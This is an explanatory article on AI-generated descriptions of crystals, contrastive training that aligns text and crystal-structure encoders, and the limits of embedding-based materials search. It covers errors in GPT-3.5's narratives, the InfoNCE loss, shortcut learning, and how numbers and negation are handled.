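GPT-3.5 suggested using SbSBr₃F₆ in hard drives and memory cards because its row listed a magnetisation of 0.298496 Bohr magnetons (the usual unit for the magnetism of atoms) per formula unit. The next three narratives, for K₃AuSe₁₃, magnesium and Ni₂Mo, have the same value to at least five decimal places. Four unrelated materials would not match this closely by chance, so the most likely explanation is that a network had learned almost nothing and returned nearly the same number each time. All the electrons in SbSBr₃F₆ should be paired, which would make its true magnetisation zero. Neither version of the paper lists magnetisation among the predicted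 properties, so it is unclear how the number got in or whether it remains in the published dataset.

The narrative ends by suggesting that further research might make it possible to synthesise the compound, which chemists had already done decades earlier. *The preparation and characterization of SeCl₃SbF₆* (Passmore, Boyle and colleagues, 1996) reports the X-ray structure of a new phase of the compound. The crystal has the same space group as the one in the narrative and a density of 3.50 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 3.71 in the narrative. The Crystallography Open Database's *Information card for entry 1541089* (2016) lists the measured cell and the paper's title. This information was public, but the row had no column for whether anyone had made the material.

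The narrative also doesn't describe how the atoms are arranged. *Materials Data on SbS(BrF2)3* (Materials Project, 2020), a short description of the same compound, does. Each antimony atom sits at the centre of an octahedron of six fluorines, 1.92 or 1.93 ångströms away. Each sulphur atom has three bromines about 2.19 ångströms away, while the nearest fluorines are at 2.91 to 3.28 ångströms. A chemist can see from these distances that the crystal is a salt of SBr₃ and SbF₆ ions. The description also contains an error, as it gives bromine a positive charge and sulphur a negative one, the reverse of what chemists would normally assign. But a model linking language to geometry could learn more about the arrangement of atoms from it than from GPT-3.5's longer narrative.

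### How popular materials return

The other examples in the preprint show a problem that better predictions would not solve. The row for magnesium describes a cubic form that the metal adopts only under very high pressure. This form has a slightly positive formation energy, so it is less stable than ordinary hexagonal magnesium. GPT-3.5 treated the positive value as a sign of stability, then listed uses of ordinary magnesium, such as aircraft parts, engine blocks and medical implants.

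GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake with a form of silica, SiO₂. The row listed a monoclinic crystal with a density of 1.66 grams per cubic centimetre. The model labelled it "most likely alpha-quartz", which is trigonal and has a density of about 2.65, and then listed the uses of quartz.

In both cases the row described an unusual structure, but the language model described the well-known material with the same formula instead. The team wanted to avoid concentrating on materials that are already popular in the literature. The first prompt does this by going through the databases row by row, but the second partly brings those materials back. GPT-3.5's information about applications comes only from its training text, so its descriptions are most specific for materials that people have already studied. For an obscure compound, it has to infer applications from the numbers or make something up. It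 said Ti₂VSe₄ had a high Seebeck coefficient, a measure of how well a material turns heat into voltage, although none of the twelve columns contains that property. It also called KNiIO₆ a rare-earth oxide, though the compound contains no rare earths.

Some errors were already in the row. Ni₂Mo has a formation energy of −0.10 eV per atom and supposedly lies 2.35 eV above the hull. If both numbers were right, the competing phases would have a formation energy of about −2.45 eV per atom, which is typical of a very stable oxide and far lower than for any nickel-molybdenum alloy. GPT-3.5 repeated the 2.35 eV figure and correctly inferred from it that the material was unstable. A stronger language model might have detected the contradiction.

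Ten examples chosen for a preprint don't show how common such errors are in 1.5 million narratives. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably avoid many of the contradictions.

### Checking a sample

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives contain "factual errors and soft inaccuracies". They had human experts and GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rate 1,067 randomly chosen narratives. The raters gave up to three stars for each of three qualities: technical accuracy, language and structure, and relevance and depth.

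The sample size comes from a standard formula for surveys:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,067

A sample of that many narratives should give percentages within three points of the true figure for the whole set 95 times in 100. The experts and GPT-4 gave similar scores. Both found the texts well organised and almost perfect in grammar, but the experts gave them lower marks for depth. That fits the printed examples, many of which go from citing a number to naming an industry in a single sentence.

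The three-point margin covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for errors the raters missed, and many would have been hard to catch. Their instructions included the narrative and the marking criteria but not the database row or the crystal structure, so they could judge whether a band gap sounded plausible but not whether it was correct. In the preprint, Park and colleagues say the accuracy rating involved a comparison with reliable sources, but the published paper omits that sentence. A star rating also doesn't give the share of narratives with at least one false statement, which would be more useful to anyone training a model on them.

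GPT-4's agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. The paper cites research in which GPT-4's choices matched human preferences 80 percent of the time, but choosing the better of two chatbot answers differs from checking facts about an obscure crystal. Two chatbot models from the same company may also make the same errors, such as claiming that a large enthalpy is good for batteries.

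Park and colleagues also tested the narratives with GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text. It identified them as AI-written with more than 92 percent accuracy. The team did this because they feared that the texts would spread online as fact and end up in the training data of other models. They write that detection reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### What the text adds

Almost everything specific in a narrative comes from the crystal structure, since both the first-principles calculations and the graph networks start from it. GPT-3.5 adds units, explanations and general knowledge about which properties suit which uses. For example, the row for K₃AuSe₁₃ gives a band gap of 0.652 eV, and the narrative adds the words "semiconductor", "solar cells" and "photovoltaic devices". These words are useful because someone searching for a solar material is more likely to type one of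 them than a number, and a text encoder can learn to connect them to the structure only if they appear with it often enough. Individual mistakes matter less here than in a reference book, unless they are systematic, as the repeated suggestion of radiation detectors is.

The text can't add a measurement that nobody has made. This especially limits its use for batteries, because none of the twelve columns records how easily ions move through the crystal, which is the first thing to know about a solid electrolyte. If a narrative recommends a lithium compound as an electrolyte, GPT-3.5 must have inferred this from the formula, the other properties or its training data on similar compounds.

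## How training brings descriptions and structures together

Once every crystal has a description, contrastive learning can align the two encoders. Winn gives no formula or settings for CLaC's version, but the method is fairly standard. The image-and-caption model CLIP and the crystal models CLaSP and MatBind show how it works in detail.

### One training step

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Their first network had to predict the exact words of each caption, which is hard because many different texts can go with the same image. They then switched to the easier task of matching the captions in a group to their images, which made learning four times as efficient in one comparison. CLIP simplified ConVIRT, a 2020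 model for medical images, and made the approach work for images in general.

With crystals, each training step starts from a batch of N crystals and their N descriptions. The encoders produce an embedding for each one, and the program then computes the similarity between every crystal and every description. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |vⱼ|)

Here uᵢ is the embedding of crystal i and vⱼ is the embedding of description j. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A batch of three might look like this (the numbers are invented):

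| | Text on salt | Text on barium titanate | Text on diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt crystal | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Barium titanate crystal | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Diamond crystal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The matching pairs are on the diagonal. Training should raise those three numbers and lower the other six. Real batches are much larger. CLIP's had 32,768 pairs and CLaSP's had 16,384, so each CLaSP batch gives a table of about 268 million similarities.

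### The loss

Training the encoders requires a single number, called the loss, that falls as the table improves. Most of these models use a loss called InfoNCE, which takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which of the N descriptions matches that row's crystal.

L(crystal→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

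The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right description. The numerator contains the similarity of the matching pair, sᵢᵢ, and the denominator sums the same expression over all N descriptions in the row. The temperature, τ, is a positive number that controls how much differences in similarity affect the probability. The logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

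The same question can start from the text. Given this description, which of the N crystals is right? The answer uses the columns of the table:

L(text→crystal) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

CLIP's loss is the average of the two. The second direction matters for a search engine, because its users start with text.

The salt row has similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1:

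- The three exponentials are 2.226, 1.350 and 1.105, which add up to 4.681.
- The match gets a probability of 2.226 ÷ 4.681 = 0.48.
- The loss is −log 0.48, or about 0.74.

At a temperature of 0.07, the similarities become 11.43, 4.29 and 1.43 before the exponentials. The match now gets a probability of 0.999, and the loss is 0.0008. The salt column (0.8, 0.4 and 0.0) gives a slightly higher loss of 0.0033 at the same temperature, because the barium titanate crystal has a similarity of 0.4 with the salt text, while the barium titanate text has a similarity of 0.3 with the salt crystal.

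The program then slightly changes the weights in both encoders to lower the loss. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that the pull on the matching pair always equals the sum of the pushes on the mismatched ones. In the salt row at a temperature of 1, the pull is 0.52, and the pushes are 0.29 on the barium titanate text and 0.24 on the diamond text (the 0.01 difference is due to rounding). Over many batches, these small changes lead the two encoders to produce similar outputs for a structure and its matching description.

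### What temperature does

In the salt row, the right description is already far ahead, yet at a temperature of 1 the loss is still 0.74. The problem is much worse in a large batch, because cosine similarity can't go above 1 or below −1. Even if a crystal had a similarity of 1 with its own description and −1 with the other 16,383 in a CLaSP-sized batch, the match would get a probability of only 0.0005. A low temperature magnifies the differences between cosines, so a clear lead gives the match a high probability and training can concentrate on the rows that are still wrong.

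Lowering the temperature also concentrates the pushes on the mismatch most easily confused with the right answer. In the salt row, the pushes are split 55 to 45 between the barium titanate text and the diamond text at a temperature of 1, and 95 to 5 at 0.07.

Wang and Liu tested extreme temperatures on images. As the temperature approached zero, only the closest mismatch counted and the network learned nothing useful. As it approached infinity, all mismatches counted equally and the results were much worse than usual. Temperatures between these extremes trade off separating images against keeping similar ones together. At 0.07, the embeddings of different images spread out evenly, which made each one easy to pick out, while at 0.2 similar images stayed clustered. A materials search would benefit from both, since it needs to separate crystals while keeping related ones close.

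Yang and colleagues fixed MatBind's temperature at 0.07. Radford and colleagues started CLIP at the same value but let training adjust it, with a lower limit of 0.01 because training became unstable below that.

### Adding a margin

At 0.07, the salt row's loss is so small that training almost stops improving it. A margin keeps up the pressure by subtracting a fixed amount, m, from the match's similarity before comparing it with the others. In its usual form, the fraction in the loss becomes

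exp((sᵢᵢ − m)/τ) / [ exp((sᵢᵢ − m)/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum now covers only the mismatches. With a margin of 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), salt's match counts as 0.5 instead of 0.8. The loss rises from 0.0008 to 0.059, about 70 times as much, and training continues to pull the pair together.

Suzuki and colleagues trained CLaSP with a loss of this type in one direction only. They multiplied the similarities by a scale factor, which is equivalent to dividing them by a temperature. To test whether the margin helped, they compared versions with and without it on validation data using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking would score 0.5. After fine-tuning, the best mean score was 0.734 without a margin and 0.783 with one.

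The gain is useful if it is real, but the scores rose and fell irregularly as the scale factor changed, and comparing the best result from each group favours lucky runs. The margin probably helps, but it is uncertain how much.

### Similar materials treated as opposites

InfoNCE treats every pairing of a crystal with another entry's description as wrong, however well the description fits. Suppose a batch contains two entries for nearly the same crystal, such as salt and a slightly compressed version of it. The first crystal might have a similarity of 0.8 with its own description and 0.78 with the second crystal's. At a temperature of 0.07, the correct description gets a probability of only 0.57, and almost all of the push away from wrong descriptions is directed at the second crystal's. Training therefore separates two materials that a researcher would want to find together.

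*Improving Molecular Contrastive Learning via Faulty Negative Mitigation and Decomposed Fragment Contrast* (2022) calls such cases "faulty negatives" and pushes molecules with similar structures apart less strongly. Crystal databases probably have the same problem because they contain many variants of the same compound. Larger batches make these cases more common. A CLaSP batch holds about four percent of the roughly 400,000 structures in its dataset, so a crystal with 25 close variants would typically share a batch with one of them.

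Gu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-guided Twin Fusion with Similarity-aware Contrast for Molecule-Text Alignment*, tried a different remedy for molecules. They shared some of the training target among similar molecules in the batch instead of assigning all of it to the exact partner. A separate model scored the similarity. In one test, the right molecule ranked first for 73.65 percent of descriptions with this change and 72.85 percent without it. A moderate amount of sharing worked best, and performance dropped sharply when the shared part made up 80 percent of the target.

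This kind of test measures the problem poorly because it counts only the exact partner as correct. A model scores no higher for also ranking a nearly identical material highly. The gain of less than one point may therefore understate both the problem and the benefit to someone looking for any material with a given property.

### The formula as a shortcut

A model can also get a low loss without learning much about structure. Both sides of a pair contain the chemical composition, since the crystal graph has an element at every node and the description normally gives the formula. There are 82,160 ways to choose three elements from 80, even ignoring their proportions, so the elements alone will often be enough to find the right description in a random batch.

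In *Exploration of crystal chemical space using text-guided generative artificial intelligence*, Park, Onwuli and Walsh (2025) used contrastive learning to align a text encoder with crystal graphs for their generative model, Chemeleon. (This is Hyunsoo Park of Imperial College London, not CLaC's first author.) In one version, the texts contained only the composition. On 128 randomly chosen pairs, matching texts and crystals had similarities close to 1, while mismatched ones had far lower similarities, many approaching −1. Because the texts didn't describe geometry, the model could match them to crystals by composition alone.

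A good model should learn to use composition, but it may learn little else. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested this problem with images. They gave each image and its captions the same unique number, printed on the image and added to the end of the text, and changed nothing else. A small model trained from scratch on this data matched images and captions perfectly, but its score fell to zero when the numbers were removed. CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, ended up worse than before the extra training. Two techniques meant to prevent shortcuts helped only partly.

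A chemical formula is a less extreme shortcut, because it gives real information about the material and different crystals can share it. But a model gets few chances to learn what separates crystals with the same formula. If CLaSP's data had one entry for diamond and one for graphite, only about one in 25 batches containing diamond would also contain graphite. In the rest, the model could match diamond to its description just by recognizing pure carbon.

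How much this matters depends on the property. Alampara and colleagues trained language models to predict properties from either the formula alone or a text version of the structure. For shear modulus, which measures stiffness, the formula alone gave an error about 20 percent higher than the best structural format. For the energies of perovskites, the family that includes barium titanate, its error was nearly six times as high. A search model that relied on composition could therefore do quite well on some requests and fail badly on others.

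*Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction* (2026) also provides some evidence about which words text encoders use. It examines MatSciBERT, an encoder trained on materials papers, inside a model that predicts properties. The encoder gave the most attention to a few overall labels, including the formula, mineral name, crystal system and space group. Attention is only a rough guide to what affects a model's output, and two of these labels, crystal system and space group, concern structure. Still, a model could use such labels to match descriptions to structures without learning about bond lengths or the surroundings of each atom.

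The obvious remedy is to make the batches harder. *BindCLIP* (2026), a model that matches drug molecules to proteins, trains on mismatches chosen to closely resemble the right answer. The equivalent for crystals would be to put diamond and graphite in the same batch. However, the closer a mismatch is to the right answer, the more likely it is to be a faulty negative. *BindCLIP* therefore filters out molecules that might bind to the protein after all, and adds a second term to the loss to keep the rest from bunching together in a distant part of the space. With crystals, the same problem might arise for two nearly identical forms of silica, though not for diamond and graphite.

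Winn reports that CLaC learned geometric representations that text-only models could not. This is encouraging, but text-only models are a weak baseline for geometry. A more direct test of whether CLaC relies on composition would be to have it match descriptions to several crystals with the same formula.

### When the description is too long

A text encoder divides a description into tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's list using the other tokens, much as message passing updates an atom from its neighbours. Finally, the encoder produces one embedding from these lists. MatBind's encoder averages them, while CLIP's uses the list for a marker placed at the end of the text.

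Many of these encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. CLIP's limit is 76, which is enough for most captions. MatBind uses MatBERT, which was trained on materials papers and has a limit of 512. Yang and colleagues cut longer texts off at the limit, which affected about 40 percent of their texts, especially those for materials with many elements.

Truncation would be a bigger problem for the narratives that Yang Jeong Park's team released in 2024. Encoders count tokens differently, but a limit of 512 would remove roughly the last third of an average narrative, where the possible uses appear. The shortened texts would still teach a model about density and formation energy but might never include the words "battery" or "solar cell". Winn doesn't identify CLaC's text encoder, so it is unclear whether CLaC has this problem.

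Truncation can be avoided. *Leveraging Language Representation for Material Recommendation, Ranking, and Exploration* (2023) describes splitting long crystal descriptions into parts that fit within 512 tokens. *LLM-Prop* (2023) uses a text encoder that accepts longer inputs, and finds that its property predictions improve with length up to 888 tokens, the most that the available graphics processors could handle. This result is for prediction rather than search, but it suggests that the later parts of a description contain useful information. A simpler option would be to put the uses at the start of the description.

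### Information that only one side has

Contrastive learning doesn't reward an encoder for keeping information that doesn't help with matching. The 2024 narratives, for example, were written without atomic coordinates or bond lengths, so bond lengths are useful to a crystal encoder trained on them only as far as they help it infer something in the text, such as the band gap. Similarly, if a description says that chemists first made a compound in 1996, nothing in the crystal graph corresponds to that date, so it is little help to the text encoder in learning a general pattern for matching.

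Bleeker and colleagues give a proof for images with several captions. Suppose one caption mentions a red car and another mentions the same car on a street. If training on the first caption leaves the image encoder with only what that caption shares with the image, the encoder no longer represents the street. The proof assumes that the encoder discards everything it doesn't need, but the training loss doesn't require this. In practice encoders keep some extra information, which Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge by testing the effect in experiments instead of relying on the proof.

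MatBind's text encoder, MatBERT, contained information about symmetry from its earlier training on papers. Yang and colleagues found that aligning it with the other encoders overwrote some of this information, even though they had set its learning rate to a hundredth of the base rate to protect what it had learned. In the last step, a small extra layer lost more of the information by compressing the text encoder's output to a sixth of its length. Suzuki and colleagues avoided the overwriting in CLaSP by keeping the weights of their text encoder, SciBERT, fixed, but the crystal encoder then has to adapt to a text encoder that never learned from crystals.

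### What a close match means

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* also works out what InfoNCE would produce with perfect training. Applied to crystals, the exponential in the loss would be proportional to

p(text | crystal) / p(text)

The top line is the probability of the text appearing with that crystal, and the bottom line is its probability across the whole dataset. The ratio is high if the text appears with this crystal much more often than with others. Suppose "solar cell" appeared in 10 percent of all narratives but in 60 percent of those for crystals of a certain type. If the phrase were the whole text, the ratio for that type would be 6.

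This is a statement about the training pairs, errors included. Nothing in it involves calculating or measuring how much light the crystal absorbs.

An error repeated throughout the narratives doesn't distort the ranking much, but it makes the repeated phrase nearly useless for searching. If radiation detection appeared in seven out of ten narratives across the whole dataset, as it does in the printed examples, the ratio could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, even for a crystal whose description was certain to mention it. Searching for a radiation detector would then hardly separate good candidates from the rest.

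Good matching is also weaker evidence of physical knowledge than it appears. When Yang and colleagues used MatBind to match structures with descriptions, the right partner came first about 99 percent of the time, yet the crystal embeddings were poor at indicating the crystal system. Evidently the model could find the right description without representing symmetry well. MatBind's text embeddings do group materials with similar band gaps, although it wasn't trained on band gap values, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared space reflects physics. But MatBind also learned from densities of electronic states, in which the gap is directly visible, so the result doesn't show that descriptions and structures alone would produce this grouping.

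Associations can still be a good guide because crystals with similar structures often have similar properties, so a crystal that resembles known ion conductors is a sensible one to examine. But a similarity of 0.8 with "solid electrolyte" has no physical unit, and it isn't an 80 percent chance of success. The salt match, also with a similarity of 0.8, had a probability of 0.48 at one temperature and 0.999 at another. Researchers still have to calculate or measure how fast lithium moves through the crystal.

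## How a written request becomes a ranked list of materials

After training, the two encoders can work together as a search engine. Winn doesn't explain how CLaC searches, but CLaSP uses a simple procedure that works for any model with a shared space for text and crystals.

### From a sentence to a list

Suppose a researcher types "narrow-bandgap material", one of the requests that Suzuki and colleagues tried on CLaSP. The crystal encoder has already processed every structure in the database and stored the embeddings, so only the request still needs encoding. The search then has three steps:

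1. The text encoder turns the request into an embedding.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and every stored one.
3. The program sorts the structures by similarity, and the researcher looks at the top of the list.

If each embedding had only two numbers, the request might be (0.8, 0.6) and three crystals might be (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four have a length of 1, so the cosine between the request and a crystal is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The first crystal scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the second 0.8 and the third 0. CLaSP's test set had 40,604 structures, each embedded as 768 numbers, so a full search takes about 31 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

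Suzuki and colleagues examined the top 100 results for "narrow-bandgap material" and for "insulator". The Crystallography Open Database doesn't record band gaps, so they used another neural network to predict them. Compared with a random sample, the predicted gaps tended to be small for "narrow-bandgap material" and large for "insulator". This is encouraging, but it checks one network's output against another's, not against measurements.

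None of the three steps uses text about the stored crystals, because CLaSP needs descriptions only during training. A newly simulated structure with no name or published paper can therefore rank first, though a search of titles and abstracts would miss it. The method relies on the new crystal resembling training crystals whose descriptions mentioned a narrow gap. CLaSP also produces an embedding for a crystal unlike anything in the training data, but there is little reason to trust its position.

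The search always returns a list, even if the database contains nothing suitable, and the top crystal's score alone doesn't show whether it is a good answer. The scores also have no common scale. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, a study of text search, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that the size of a score difference is comparable only within one search model.

To turn scores into probabilities, researchers would need many requests for which experts had already labelled materials as suitable or unsuitable. They could then count how often materials with a given score were suitable. *MatQuery* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar check of a language model that judged whether a given database was needed to answer a question. The model's stated probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and an adjustment based on known answers reduced this error to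 about 1 point.

### Measuring a ranking

Three measures are common, and the same search can score very differently on each. For example, a search might return ten crystals, with suitable ones only at positions 1 and 4.

Recall@k is the share of suitable entries that appear in the first k positions. Here Recall@3 is 1/2. In tests with exactly one right answer per request, Recall@k is the share of requests whose answer appears in the first k positions.

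ROC-AUC, the measure used in the earlier comparison of CLaSP's margins, is the share of suitable–unsuitable pairs in which the suitable crystal ranks higher. Two suitable and eight unsuitable crystals make 16 pairs. The suitable crystal at position 1 ranks above all eight unsuitable ones and the one at position 4 ranks above six, so the ROC-AUC is 14/16, or 0.875.

Average precision rewards putting suitable entries near the top:

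AP = (1/P) Σ (i / rᵢ)

P is the number of suitable entries and rᵢ is the position of the i-th one. In the example, AP = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

Replacing each unsuitable crystal with ten similar ones moves the second suitable crystal from position 4 to position 22, so the user has to go through many more wrong answers to reach it. The ROC-AUC is still 0.875 (140 of 160 pairs), but the average precision falls to (1/1 + 2/22) / 2 = 0.55.

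Fewer than 0.4 percent of the structures in Suzuki and colleagues' test set counted as correct for any given keyword, which would have pushed average precision towards zero. They therefore measured it on smaller sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect structures. For "superconductor", they used 56 of each, although the full test set had 40,548 incorrect ones. The resulting scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how many of the first 20 results would be right in a real search.

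### When suitable materials are rare

Suppose 50 structures out of 40,000 suit a request, and a researcher keeps everything above some similarity score. This cutoff catches 80 percent of the suitable structures and wrongly lets in 10 percent of the others:

- Right answers: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- Wrong answers: 39,950 × 0.1 = 3,995
- Share that is right: 40 ÷ 4,035, or about 1 percent

If the search's hit rate rises linearly with its false-alarm rate on either side of this cutoff, its ROC-AUC is 0.85. That is higher than CLaSP's average of 0.78 over six keywords, but most of the list is still wrong because there are 799 unsuitable structures for every suitable one. For half of the list to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

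Even so, the search has cut the number of candidates by a factor of ten and lost only a fifth of the good ones. That is valuable if the next step is a calculation that takes hours per structure, but much less so if it is weeks of laboratory work. The first 20 entries may well contain a higher share of right answers than all 4,035, but the two rates alone can't show this. Counting the right answers among the top 20 in the full database would be a useful test.

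### MatBind's near-perfect score

MatBind, which Yang and colleagues released in July 2026, did far better than this on its main test. They built it from 155,361 Materials Project entries, using four kinds of data: crystal structures, text, densities of electronic states (how many states electrons can occupy at each energy) and powder X-ray diffraction patterns. A diffraction pattern is the series of peaks that X-rays produce when they scatter off a powdered sample, and laboratories use it to identify crystals. Yang and colleagues simulated these patterns from the structures. Nearly all the entries had text, but only 63,040 had densities of states.

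During training, the researchers paired each material's structure with each of the other three kinds of data, but never paired those three with one another. They then tested the model on 7,769 entries held back from training. When matching structures to text, or text to structures, it ranked the correct match first about 99 percent of the time. For structures and densities of states, the figure was about 84 percent. The model also matched text with densities of states well, although the two were never paired in training.

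Diffraction was the weak point, mainly because different structures can produce almost identical patterns. Starting from a pattern alone, MatBind ranked the right structure first 59 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues then added a short text giving the composition, crystal system and space group, and ranked the candidates by a weighted sum:

S = αS(diffraction) + (1 − α)S(text)

With the text added, the right structure came first for 62 percent of the patterns. It was among the first five for 84 percent, compared with 81 percent without the text. The best results came with α between 0.7 and 0.8, which gives diffraction more weight than text. The gain is surprisingly small for such informative text. When the exact composition is known, discarding every candidate with a different one would probably leave very few in a pool of this size. MatBind instead treats composition as one more kind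 of similarity, so a structure with the wrong elements can still come first.

The 0.99 for text depends on what the texts contain. Yang and colleagues produced them with Robocrystallographer, a program that writes descriptions using fixed rules rather than a language model. As Ganose and Jain explain in *Robocrystallographer* (2019), the program assigns a charge to each atom, finds the crystal's symmetry and checks whether the structure matches a known mineral type. It then decides which atoms are bonded and uses the bonds to work out whether the crystal consists of a continuous framework, sheets, chains or separate molecules, and what shape the neighbours form around each atom.

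Ganose and Jain gave the program only the unit cell and atomic positions of gallium arsenide. The output gives the mineral type (zincblende) and the space group, and describes each gallium atom as bonded to four arsenic atoms, 2.49 ångströms away, in corner-sharing tetrahedra. The charges are less reliable than the geometry, because the program infers them from typical values and can fail on unusual compounds. The Materials Project's description of SbSBr₃F₆ follows the same pattern, but it reverses the charges on sulphur and bromine, which looks like a failure of this kind.

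According to *ZEBRA-Prop* (2026), which uses the same program for property prediction, the descriptions follow a single format covering the overall structure, its separate components and each atom's surroundings. They include no information about band gaps, stability or uses.

A Robocrystallographer text gives the formula, so MatBind may be able to find most of the correct matches from composition alone. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a request for "a stable wide-gap insulator", which gives no formula. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues didn't test such requests.

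The request for an insulator contains no chemical formula to match, its key words don't appear in the training texts, and it has thousands of right answers. MatBind might still do fairly well, because its text embeddings group materials with similar band gaps. But a test in which every text has one correct structure can't measure that ability. Yang and colleagues present their work as a controlled benchmark and leave tests on ordinary scientific writing for later.

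### CLaC's property test

The CLaC team tested property requests, and Winn reports that the model beat a baseline. He doesn't name the properties or the baseline, or give a score or the number of structures searched.

How good a ranking looks depends heavily on the baseline. If 50 structures in 40,000 are suitable, a random ranking will put an average of 0.025 of them in the first 20 places. A model that gets just one suitable structure into the first 20 beats this by a factor of 40, even though the other 19 are unsuitable. A network trained to predict the property directly would be a much stronger baseline. If the model had already trained on narratives about the crystals it was searching, the test would also partly measure memorization.

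Winn's report shows that the researchers tested the right kind of task, which MatBind's benchmark didn't test, but the report doesn't show how often a user would get a correct answer.

### Numbers, negation and several conditions

Real requests are often more exact than "narrow-bandgap material". A researcher might want a stable, lead-free material with a band gap below 1.1 electronvolts. This request includes a number, an exclusion and several conditions that must all hold. Studies of text and images suggest that embeddings handle all three poorly.

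*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well embedding models distinguish numbers, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15 percent of a company. In one answer an investor owns 20 percent, and in the other 5 percent. A model succeeds if it embeds the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. The 13 models were right 54 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. Encoders of the older BERT type, the type used in CLaSP and MatBind, averaged 51 percent. Those built from large language models averaged 56 percent, and one reached 74 percent on numbers such as 0.8.

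Changing a number's format, such as from 8% to 0.08, also changed the results. A materials search might likewise give different results for limits of 100 meV and 0.1 eV, which are the same energy. Training on narratives with many band gap values could help, but "below 1.1" and "above 1.1" differ by only one word, and contrastive training rarely forces a model to distinguish such phrases. *NumColBERT* (2026) proposes a remedy for text search but still describes numerical conditions as a weakness of embeddings.

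Negation causes similar trouble. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to search 25,000 images with 900 short requests, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. The top image was right about 45 percent of the time. They explain that captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so a model can do well in training by matching the named objects and ignoring the word "no". The same is probably true of crystals, since few descriptions list the elements a material lacks. A request for a material "without lead" could easily bring up lead compounds.

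CLIP did carry some information about negation. Sammani and colleagues used 4,000 captions and their negated versions to find a direction in the text encoder that separated the two. Shifting the encoder's internal values in that direction during a search raised the share of top results that were correct without any retraining, but only to 54 percent.

The problem also affects text search. Abrishamchian and colleagues edited documents to reverse a single claim, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited versions, and compared the scores that search models gave to each version. Two embedding models scored the original higher in 56 and 52 percent of pairs, close to chance, and the typical difference in score was tiny. BM25, an older method based on matching words, scored the original higher in 69 percent.

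Using a single similarity score makes it hard to combine conditions, because a strong match on one can make up for a failure on another. A very stable lead compound with exactly the right band gap may score higher than a lead-free material that only just meets each condition. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested this with shopping requests in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. Each request set seven to nine requirements, such as colour and material, with several acceptable options for each, and only two of the 50,000 products met them all.

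Researchers compared models that use one embedding per text with models that keep a separate embedding for each token. With separate embeddings, the program finds the best match in the product description for each part of the request, then averages the results. The Jina v4 model can work either way, so it allows a fair comparison. After extra training on such requests, the version with many embeddings found about twice as many of the right products in its first two results as the single-embedding version, and about 60 percent more in its first hundred.

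Agarwal and colleagues also prove that part of this gap is unavoidable. For a certain family of requests with m requirements, one embedding per text can rank every right answer above every wrong one only if its length grows exponentially with m. With several embeddings per text, their total size needs to grow no faster than m⁶. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that an embedding's length limits which sets of top results a search can return. These worst-case results don't imply that a 768-number embedding is too short for a request with three conditions. Poor handling of numbers and negation is probably the more immediate problem for materials searches.

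### Adding database filters

A database can apply exact conditions without these difficulties. For the example request, a filter would exclude lead, set a maximum energy above hull and require a band gap between zero and 1.1 electronvolts. A language model can write the filter from the user's request. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of hackathon projects, describes MP-LLM, a tool that turns requests such as "find all stable oxides with a band gap over 2 eV" into Materials Project queries. Generating queries worked better than asking the language model to name the matching entries itself.

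Zhang and Chen measured how often such translations are right. They wrote database queries with known results, had a language model phrase most of them as questions, and tested another model on 800 of these using samples from six materials databases. The second model returned exactly the right result for 56.5 percent of the questions, and for 82.4 percent when given three worked examples. The examples resembled the test questions, so accuracy may be lower than 82.4 percent on unfamiliar requests.

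Translating a request also requires deciding what its vague words mean. "Stable" could mean an energy above hull of exactly zero or anything under 50 meV per atom, and the two filters give different lists. In a small trial by Zhang and Chen that included many incomplete requests, systems that never asked the user a question gave invalid answers in up to 40 percent of sessions. Asking questions didn't solve the problem, because most of them concerned details that didn't affect the result.

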